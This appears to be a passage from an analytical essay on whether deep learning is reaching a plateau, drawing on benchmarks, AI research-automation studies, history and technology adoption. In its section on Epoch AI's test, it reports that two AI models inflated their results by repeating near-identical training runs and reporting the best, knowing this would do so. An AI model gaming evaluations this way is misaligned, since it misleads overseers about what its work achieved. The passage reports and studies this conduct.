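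Chollet himself accepts this kind of help. In his response to OpenAI's scores, he allowed general settings available to every customer but ruled out harnesses that were built for the test or contained knowledge of its format. The distinction is sensible because people who write a harness for one test build some of their own understanding of that test into it.

The critics' reply, as usually stated, cannot be tested, because they can call any successful system a hybrid afterwards. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance which parts make a system a hybrid. If the added software is the main reason for a system's success, then adding it to an old network should produce most of the gain, and removing it from a new one should eliminate most of the gain. AlphaGo would probably meet the second condition, because its networks played much worse without its search program. The reply fits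 olympiad mathematics poorly, since language models reached gold-medal scores in 2025 without a proof checker during the contest.

It also matters whether people or the network wrote the symbolic part, meaning the explicit rules or code. People wrote AlphaGo's search program. But ARC Prize found that Astra, when playing the unfamiliar games, described their mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Marcus can fairly say that symbols turned out to be useful, as he expected, though his opponents can reply that a network trained by gradient descent produced them.

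The 2026 open competition makes it even harder to separate deep learning from other methods. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on the second version with 91.25%, against 24.03% for the previous year's winner. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the system ran on open-source AI without internet access. Faisal credits the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, in which a system learns or searches while it works on a puzzle. One form of test-time adaptation is gradient descent on the puzzle's own examples, which is still deep learning, although the training happens later than usual.

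Whether deep learning has reached a plateau depends less on what the term covers than on whether new results keep coming. A critic who reserves the term for networks that answer in one pass without tools may be right that such networks have a low ceiling, but people can also give networks tools and run them for more than one pass.

### Seeing, and being right every time

Current models still do some easy things badly. A weakness suggests a ceiling if data, computing power and a clear way to score results have been available for years, people have tried hard to fix it, and stronger models do no better. If one of those conditions is missing, the problem may just not be ready to be solved yet.

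*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, to test whether a model is right every time as well as whether it can be right at all. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

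Part of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would manage this only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The test also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The result is still a problem for anyone who wants to leave a model unattended. Across all 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

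Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models made significant progress on the questions in six months. The models seem to be on their way to solving these questions rather than reaching a ceiling. Some improvement was likely anyway, because choosing questions that a model happened to get wrong understates its ability.

Vision is a more serious candidate for a ceiling. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial puzzles, also found that misreading the picture was the most common error, ahead of reasoning badly about it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses using 2,876 questions in seven categories of visual task, so the problem is not limited to one set of pictures.

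The widest gap between people and models is in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which used 17 tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 of 85 questions right, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. A likely reason is that most models convert a picture into a list of numbers before they start to reason. If that list leaves out where one thin line crosses another, the model can't recover it by reasoning, whereas a person can look at the picture again.

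These models were from mid-2026, and the test was new. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), which measures how reliably models describe what is in a picture, found that its reliability gap narrowed as models got stronger, which is some evidence against a fixed ceiling.

Many of these tasks are also ready problems in the sense used here. A program can draw millions of pictures of tangled lines or overlapping shapes and record the right answer for each, so laboratories have unlimited data and a clear score. Vision is therefore a good place to look for a real ceiling. If laboratories train heavily on such pictures and the models still fail at new kinds of visual task, that will strongly support Marcus's argument. If the models stop failing, the earlier failures were more likely due to neglect.

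### Robots in ordinary rooms

In 2018 Marcus suggested testing AI with a robot that could build things from instructions, from tents to IKEA shelves, without vast amounts of trial and error. Chollet mentions a test in which a robot enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he sees progress toward such robots, but only from combining deep learning with hand-built models of the world. His example is Waymo's driverless car, which uses networks to update a three-dimensional model of its surroundings. Engineers wrote many assumptions into that model. The case for such hybrids is stronger in robotics than in mathematics or puzzles.

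A lack of data can explain the difficulty with robots without a ceiling. People have never recorded the forces and finger movements of housework on anything like the scale of the text on the web. Practice is also slow, since a robot that attempts a one-minute task day and night makes only about 526,000 attempts a year. Matching the 30 million self-play positions that trained one of AlphaGo's networks would take one robot 57 years, or a thousand robots about three weeks.

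If it is accurate, a simulator can supply practice much faster than a physical robot can. A rigid leg on a hard floor is fairly easy to simulate, but a wet sponge or a tangled cable is much harder. It is also hard to score a robot that washes every plate but breaks one. Household robotics therefore lacks plentiful practice and clear scoring, so its slow progress is weak evidence about what gradient descent could do with enough data.

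### Learning on the job

A language model normally doesn't improve over months of work as a new employee does, because its parameters are frozen after training. Chollet considers this a basic defect, since a model that only retrieves what it stored in the past will cope badly with a changing world.

Training the model further on new material can destroy old knowledge. For example, a network with two inputs, an output of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights equal to 1 correctly outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. Suppose it is then trained on one new example, in which the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 3. Only w₁ changes, because the second input is zero. Once w₁ rises to 3, the network gets the new example right, but it now outputs 4 for the old one.

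The network is large enough to get both answers right, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and gradient descent finds those weights if the network trains on both examples together. DeepMind's Atari program used much the same remedy when it trained on random samples of old moves. For a large model, the drawback is that developers have to keep old material, mix it with the new and check that nothing important has broken.

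The alternative is to keep the parameters fixed and let the model take notes, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness does. Notes work well for facts and plans, but they are probably a poor substitute for skills that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down.

Neither difficulty is a ceiling in principle, and the systems that adjust their own parameters during an ARC puzzle show that parameters don't have to be frozen. But there is no clear score for learning in a job. To measure it over a year, someone would have to follow a system for that long and separate what it learned from changes in the job and in the underlying model.

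### Learning from few examples

Marcus illustrated the gap between people and networks with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister aged between 10 and 21. A person given this definition can say at once whether they have any schmisters. He wrote that deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a definition like this and worked best with thousands of examples or more. That is no longer true of pretrained models, which can use a definition or a few examples in a prompt. Each ARC puzzle gives only three or four example pairs. In the games of ARC's third version, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

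Pretraining a language model takes far more words than a child encounters. By a common estimate, a child hears or reads around 100 million words by the early teens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times as many. Chollet counts this against deep learning because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a child also learns from sight, touch and other people, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, but the network still needs all that text.

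Deep learning's need for data limits it more on some problems than on others. Developers can pretrain a model once and then use it for thousands of tasks, so a few examples of each may be enough. The need for data becomes an obstacle when little of what the model learned in pretraining applies to the new task. If doctors have recorded only fifty cases of a disease, and nothing in the existing literature resembles it, a larger model has no more data to learn from than a smaller one. Progress then depends on someone collecting more cases or finding a method that needs fewer.

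## Whether slower progress would mean a plateau

A period of a few years in which deep learning solved no new kinds of problems would be weak evidence of a plateau by itself, because such successes are rare even when progress is good. On the strict count, there were six clear cases in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, or 0.6 a year. If they arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of none in a given three-year period is e^(−1.8), or about 17%, and the chance of none in five years is about 5%. The lull from 2017 to 2019 could therefore have been bad luck, and a new one would have to last about five years to be meaningful evidence of a plateau.

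The sceptics therefore need a reason to expect a slowdown to last. Marcus, Davis and Chollet looked for one in deep learning itself, and others in the history of AI, where one approach after another has risen quickly and then faded.

### How earlier methods lost their place

The usual examples are perceptrons, expert systems and support vector machines. A perceptron, which Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, is a network with one layer of adjustable weights. With two inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of what such networks cannot compute.

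The simplest example is the rule "one or the other, but not both". The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) should give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t, and their sum must be greater than 2t. The input (0, 0) should give 0, so t cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so the perceptron outputs 1 for (1, 1), where the right answer is 0, no matter how much data or computing power is used to train it.

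Expert systems, popular in the 1980s, applied rules that engineers wrote by hand. Nobody proved a limit of this kind for them. Hao (2019) explains in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* that a system needed too many rules before it could do anything useful, which raised costs and slowed the work.

A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The winners of the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 applied these machines to image features that people had designed. The machines worked as well after 2012 as before, but networks that learned their own features worked better.

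Perceptrons ran into a proven limit, expert systems became too expensive, and support vector machines met a stronger competitor. These causes are so different that they give little guidance about what would end deep learning, or when. Money and interest dried up for some years after perceptrons declined, and again after expert systems did, but support vector machines were followed directly by the burst of progress in 2012. This history is better evidence that something will eventually replace deep learning than that progress will plateau.

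### A forecast from 16,625 abstracts

Hao, writing in January 2019, tried to measure these rises and falls. She downloaded the abstracts of every paper in the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, an online archive, up to November 2018, and tracked how often researchers used particular words. She found three shifts:

- By the early 2000s, machine learning had replaced systems built from rules. Words such as "logic" and "constraint" became rarer, while "data" and "performance" became more common.
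- After 2012, neural networks pulled ahead of other kinds of machine learning.
- After AlphaGo's first win over a professional, in October 2015, mentions of reinforcement learning rose quickly.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that in every decade researchers had argued heatedly over competing ideas until the whole community converged on one. Hao listed the dominant ideas as neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks (which reason with probabilities) in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. Domingos expected the 2020s to be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end.

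The word counts support less of this list than they appear to. The archive's AI section begins in 1993, so the counts don't cover the first four decades on the list. For the 1990s and 2000s, Hao herself found steady competition among several methods, which is hard to reconcile with one method dominating each decade. Neural networks also appear on the list twice, and they proved most useful after they had fallen out of favour.

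Seven years into the 2020s, the forecast has been wrong about deep learning in the broad sense. Every solution to a clearly new kind of problem since 2020 has depended on a large network trained by gradient descent. Something like Domingos's pattern did occur within the field, where Transformers displaced recurrent networks in a few years.

In August 2019, Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* reported a more optimistic prediction from Domingos, that deep learning could drive another 20 years of advances on its own. The investor Frank Chen had guessed 40 years. Domingos may have meant that deep learning would stop dominating research but keep producing results. If so, the end of an era in Hao's sense would not be a plateau.

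### A method that absorbs its successors

Modern networks descend from the perceptron through many additions, such as hidden layers. For example, a perceptron with two binary inputs can be given a hidden layer of two rectified units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output h₁ − 2h₂. It then gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, which it could not do without the hidden layer. Whether the perceptron faded or developed therefore depends on whether one still calls these networks perceptrons.

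Deep learning in the wide sense has kept growing by incorporating new methods. Attention, diffusion and training against a proof checker all became part of it because engineers could train the resulting networks by gradient descent. Support vector machines had no comparable way to incorporate AlexNet. Deep learning is therefore unusual among methods that stayed much the same until something displaced them. The digital computer may be a closer comparison, since engineers have replaced nearly every part of it since the 1940s while keeping the basic idea, but one example can't support much of a forecast.

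The comparison counters the argument about past methods, but only by making deep learning's future depend on further inventions. If nobody had invented the Transformer or found a way to train models to reason, deep learning would have achieved much less since 2017.

### Why an early curve says little about its ceiling

Many technologies improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a limit. On a chart, this path looks like a stretched S. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve:

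y = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, t is the time in years, and y starts at 1. While y is far below K, the formula gives almost the same values as e^(rt), an exponential curve that has no ceiling. With r = 0.693, the exponential doubles every year:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
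| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After three years, the lowest figure is only 6.5% below the highest, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. The early data alone can't show whether the ceiling is 100 or 1,000, or whether there is one at all. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence against a later plateau.

A flattening curve can also mislead. No score can exceed 100%, so scores on any benchmark that systems master will plateau, regardless of progress on other tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that a 2013 chart of speech recognition might have helped readers predict the scores for 2015, but could not have helped them predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

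Several S-curves can add up to steady progress. Suppose each invention yields gains of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 in its first five years and then nothing, and a new invention arrives every second year. Total gains alternate between 7 and 6 a year indefinitely, even though each invention runs out. If the inventions stop, the gains from the year of the last one onward are 7, 6, 6, 3, 1 and 0. In the first year with a missing invention, the total is 6 instead of 7, which few people would notice, and the steep decline starts only the year after.

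In this example, progress stays fast for a while after new ideas have run out. A field can also look stalled just before a new invention starts to produce results.

The second of these is roughly what happened after the disappointments of November 2024. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* distinguished a slowdown in pretraining from a slowdown in deep learning as a whole, and pointed to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as a possible way forward. It also noted that o1's scores rose steadily only when each step multiplied the computing used, so this approach had diminishing returns too. It predicted that progress would continue, but more slowly than in the dozen years after AlexNet.

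AI progress sped up instead of slowing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several candidate curves on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

### Whether researchers think new ideas are needed

If steady progress requires new inventions, it matters how many more the field needs. In a survey of 475 people published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, a view similar to Gleave's in 2019. As with Marcus's wall, failing to reach artificial general intelligence this way would not by itself be a plateau.

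Sutskever has drawn the same distinction. He believes that new ideas are needed but does not predict a plateau without them. In November 2024, after saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off, he told Reuters that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". A year later, on Patel's podcast, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said research was returning with much bigger computers. He then added on social media that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. As Obsolete observes, his company has far less money than its rivals, which gives him a reason to prefer a world where ideas matter more than spending.

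Bengio, Clare and Prunkl were more hopeful about the supply of new techniques. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), they pointed out that the year's large gains in mathematics and science had come mostly without larger training runs. They took this as a sign that more clever techniques remained to be found and that continued improvement was more likely than a plateau. The inference is reasonable, but the success of reinforcement learning on checkable answers shows only that at least one valuable technique remained to be found in 2024, not how many are left.

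Deep learning needs new ideas as well as money and chips. Scaling language models 50,000-fold barely raised their scores on the first ARC-AGI puzzles until laboratories trained them to reason. This is a clear counterexample to the view, held by some people, that ideas matter little. In November 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* attributed the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-6 simply to scale.

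A more worrying possibility, which Axios reported in 2019, is that years of single-minded work on deep learning could crowd out the next breakthrough. Domingos complained that students were "very seduced by deep learning". This risk is the best reason to think a slowdown could lead to a plateau. Neural networks were ready in 2012 because a few groups had kept working on them while most researchers preferred other methods. If almost everyone now works on deep learning and it falters, there may be no equally developed alternative.

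The laboratories hope that AI will supply the missing ideas. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could now handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, which still leaves the shifts to people. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says automated research might only speed up the present kind of AI, or might change it fundamentally. This difference is crucial to the plateau argument, because moving faster along an S-curve only reaches its ceiling sooner, and getting past that ceiling requires a fundamentally new approach.

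### Testing AI models as inventors

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of time on graphics chips, a strong existing method to improve on, and no access to the internet. It had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

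GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain when scores were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous comparison puts it at 35%, but does not account for the method slowing training. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting good ones. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this makes a useless method look useful. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Both models predicted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores.

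Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published technique, but its output didn't mention the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique and stopped after several experiments went badly. Even with the right idea, the models evidently had trouble making it work.

The task in Epoch AI's test had a clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such a score to work toward. The agents were given the main questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the language model, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents'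 papers as if for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after weak tests on small or artificial data sets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When their own automated reviewers rejected the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their language-model budget unspent.

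Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models now outperform.

Models proved VP ≠ VNP in November but did very poorly at improving their own training, perhaps partly because feedback on training methods is slower and less reliable. A proof checker can accept or reject a step almost at once, while a new training method takes hours of computing to test, and chance affects the result. Research on AI also includes deciding which question is worth asking, and no program scores that choice. Models that got better at mathematics by practising against a checker may find much less to practise on in AI research.

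### How fast the laboratories are moving

Measurements from inside the companies disagree about whether progress is speeding up. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote more than 75% of its working code but that research as a whole had not sped up significantly. The share of code changes that staff handed over completely to an agent had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. An index built from 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before.

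That is a 30% faster rise, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with both no acceleration and a considerable one. Google attributed the unusually high score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more money and computing power. The company's leaders have made bolder claims. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said that same week that Gemini was already helping to build the next Gemini. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive who helped build the 2013 Atari program, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He may have been describing newer work, but an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

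METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that model scores had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR thought that AI's own contribution accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of between 1.15 and 1.3 times, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

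Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

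METR's case against other causes is not conclusive either. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's argument that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Yet an invention on an S-curve can keep producing gains for several years, so one year of faster progress might still be the steep part of the curve that reasoning models began.

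Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, far more than the doubling METR found. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but the two figures need not conflict. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by two of the researchers on the Kirgis study, invokes Amdahl's law, a rule about the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole goes

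1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With half the work going 12 times faster, the total is 1.85 times faster. Making that half a hundred times faster raises the figure only to 1.98, because the other half takes as long as ever.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows that agents help with some research tasks much more than others. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The figures show that the unassisted share of the work is shrinking, which by Amdahl's law would raise the overall speed of research. But people chose the research programme these tasks belong to, and the figures don't show agents finding the next method.

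### Forecasts to 2030 and 2040

AI's success in mathematics has led some people to expect it to match human experts sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

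Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected Hoffmann's scaling formula, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so rapidly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Patel's forecast holds only if the recent pattern in mathematics carries over to research with slow feedback and vague goals, and the tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis's team show no sign of that yet. But both groups used models that were already out of date by November, and agents at OpenAI had doubled their success rate on short research tasks in seven months. Erdil's median date of 2040 leaves room for a lull of several years, in which deep learning solves few new kinds of problems while researchers look for the next invention. It is hard to reconcile with a lasting plateau, though.

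## Room left in applying methods that already work

Headroom in application is the useful work that existing methods could do but aren't yet doing. Even if researchers never solved another new kind of problem with deep learning, companies, hospitals and governments could still spend decades adopting what already works.

As a hypothetical example, suppose invention stops today, when people use existing methods for 10% of the work those methods could usefully do, and that each year they extend them to 8% of the remaining work. The share in use would rise to 61% after ten years, 83% after twenty and 93% after thirty. Anyone who judged AI by how much people used it would see rapid growth long after invention had stopped. Neither growing use nor slow adoption is therefore evidence of whether invention has stopped.

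### Discovery and implementation

The clearest early statement of this idea is Kai-Fu Lee's *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018). Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, wrote that AI had moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation. He argued that the important work had shifted from elite research laboratories to businesses, which could apply deep learning to a nearly infinite number of domains, much as earlier generations had applied electricity to lighting, cooking and trains. Lee also used the word "plateau", by which he meant the high ground that deep learning had lifted AI onto and that companies were now exploring.

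Lee expected little from invention in the near future. AI had seen one true breakthrough in 60 years, he wrote, and would need dozens more to reach general intelligence. Deng's 2015 advice to start-ups had also assumed that existing methods had many uses left, but Lee built a theory of international competition on that assumption. According to a review of his book *AI Superpowers* in Fortune (2018), an age of discovery favours brilliant researchers, who were supposed to be Silicon Valley's advantage. Lee thought an age of implementation would favour China's data and hard-working entrepreneurs. He invested in Chinese AI companies, so he had a financial interest in that conclusion.

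His argument about discovery has held up poorly, since all six of the clearly new kinds of problem solved after 2016 were solved after he wrote. But he also argued that there was room left in applying existing methods. That part has held up well, and each of the six solutions has added to the work that existing methods can do.

### Why use comes later than ability

An insurer that wants a network to settle claims for damaged cars first needs data. It may have years of old claims, but in several formats, with some photographs missing and some decisions wrong. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Kai-Fu Lee described this stage as hard, dirty and ugly work, and said that nobody hands a company its data ready to use.

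The network must then be reliable, which is different from being accurate on average. Say that it gets 97% of 1,000 claims right and that a person takes ten minutes to settle a claim. Without the network, the job takes 10,000 minutes. If nobody knows which 30 answers are wrong, somebody has to check them all:

| Time to check one claim | Checking | Redoing 30 claims | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
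| 2 minutes | 2,000 | 300 | 2,300 minutes | 77% |
| 9 minutes | 9,000 | 300 | 9,300 minutes | 7% |

If checking takes nine minutes, raising the accuracy to 99% increases the saving only from 7% to 9%. The company saves much more if it can stop checking most claims, but to do that it has to know which ones the network will get wrong. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, helped write a February 2026 paper on this problem. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they want developers to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

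The next step is to integrate the network with the company's other software. It has to read from the claims system and write to the payments system, both of which may be decades old, and somebody has to decide what it may do without permission. The company also has to reorganise the work around it, because a decision that takes a second instead of ten minutes is of little use to a customer who still waits a week for the garage's estimate. Finally, a regulator may require the insurer to explain why it refused a claim.

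A better model helps with some of these stages much more than others. It may need fewer examples and make fewer mistakes, but it can't make the garage answer sooner.

### Electric motors in factories

The economist Paul David used the electrification of American factories to explain why a major technology can take decades to raise productivity. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied under 5% of the power for factory machines, as David (1990) reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

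| Year | Share of factory drive from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1883 | Probable first use |
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

A steam-powered factory usually had one central engine, which turned metal shafts that ran under the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only one machine was running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

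Factory owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In 1895, an engineering professor visiting a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found one motor driving 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but work inside it went on much as before. Later factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Finally, factories adopted unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor.

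In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) explain that unit drive removed the need for heavy overhead shafts, so companies could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and engineers could alter one department without shutting down the rest. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and 13 of the 14 main industry groups sped up.

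David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. If an old plant costs $100 a day to run, and a new one would cost $80 plus $30 in building repayments, a sensible owner keeps the old one. The calculation changes when the old plant wears out, because the owner then has to pay for a building anyway. Electricity also became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914.

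The end of mass immigration from Europe gave employers another reason to reorganise, because it helped to raise hourly wages, relative to other prices, by 50 to 70% in about ten years. Before 1885 most motors produced less than one horsepower, so some of the 46 years from 1883 to 1929 went on improving the motors and the power stations rather than putting a finished invention to use.

A company doesn't have to put up a building to adopt a language model, which is a good reason to expect a shorter lag. But many companies have so far done what the Taftville mill did. They have given their staff a chatbot and left the jobs, approvals and order of work unchanged.

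### Radiology since 2016

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better than them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

He had good technical reasons for optimism. Looking for one disease in a scan is image classification, and hospitals held millions of scans with doctors' reports. In 2017 a team at Stanford reported that its convolutional network, CheXNet, detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists.

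Reliability was the first difficulty. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two American hospital systems. It ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without 93% of the time on new X-rays from those two systems, but 82% of the time at a third. In the training X-rays, about 34% of patients at one system had pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other. The network could distinguish the two systems almost perfectly, so it could score well partly by recognising where an X-ray came from.

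By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. For most of these, the maker had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a weaker requirement than showing that patients do better. Many of the devices perform a single task, such as flagging a possible bleed in the brain, so a hospital would need dozens to cover an ordinary day's scans.

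Demand for radiologists still rose. In September 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Reading scans is only part of the job. Researchers who followed radiologists at three Canadian hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. By Amdahl's law, doubling reading speed would make the whole job only 1.22 times as fast, and instant reading would make it 1.56 times as fast. Hospitals could also use the time saved to scan more patients.

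The best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial of about 106,000 women, the hospitals used AI to give half the mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in this half and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual method.

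Finding more cancers could just mean finding harmless ones, so the researchers waited two years to see how many women developed cancer between screenings. The results, reported in January 2026, were 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but it met the trial's main requirement that AI do no worse. Recruitment had begun in April 2021, so getting this result took almost five years, and by then the software's makers had replaced the tested version with newer ones.

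The Swedish hospitals gained by changing who read which scans. Only giving radiologists AI predictions can achieve much less. In an experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, AI was more accurate than most of the participating radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight.

General models are a newer possibility, and a single one could in principle replace dozens of single-purpose devices. In a September 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, specialists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%. Both models are now old, and this rate of improvement is a reason not to treat GPT-5's score as a limit.

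Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. That defence is reasonable for breast screening, but his original advice was about whether to train radiologists at all, and hospitals would be worse off if they had followed it.

### How far AI has spread

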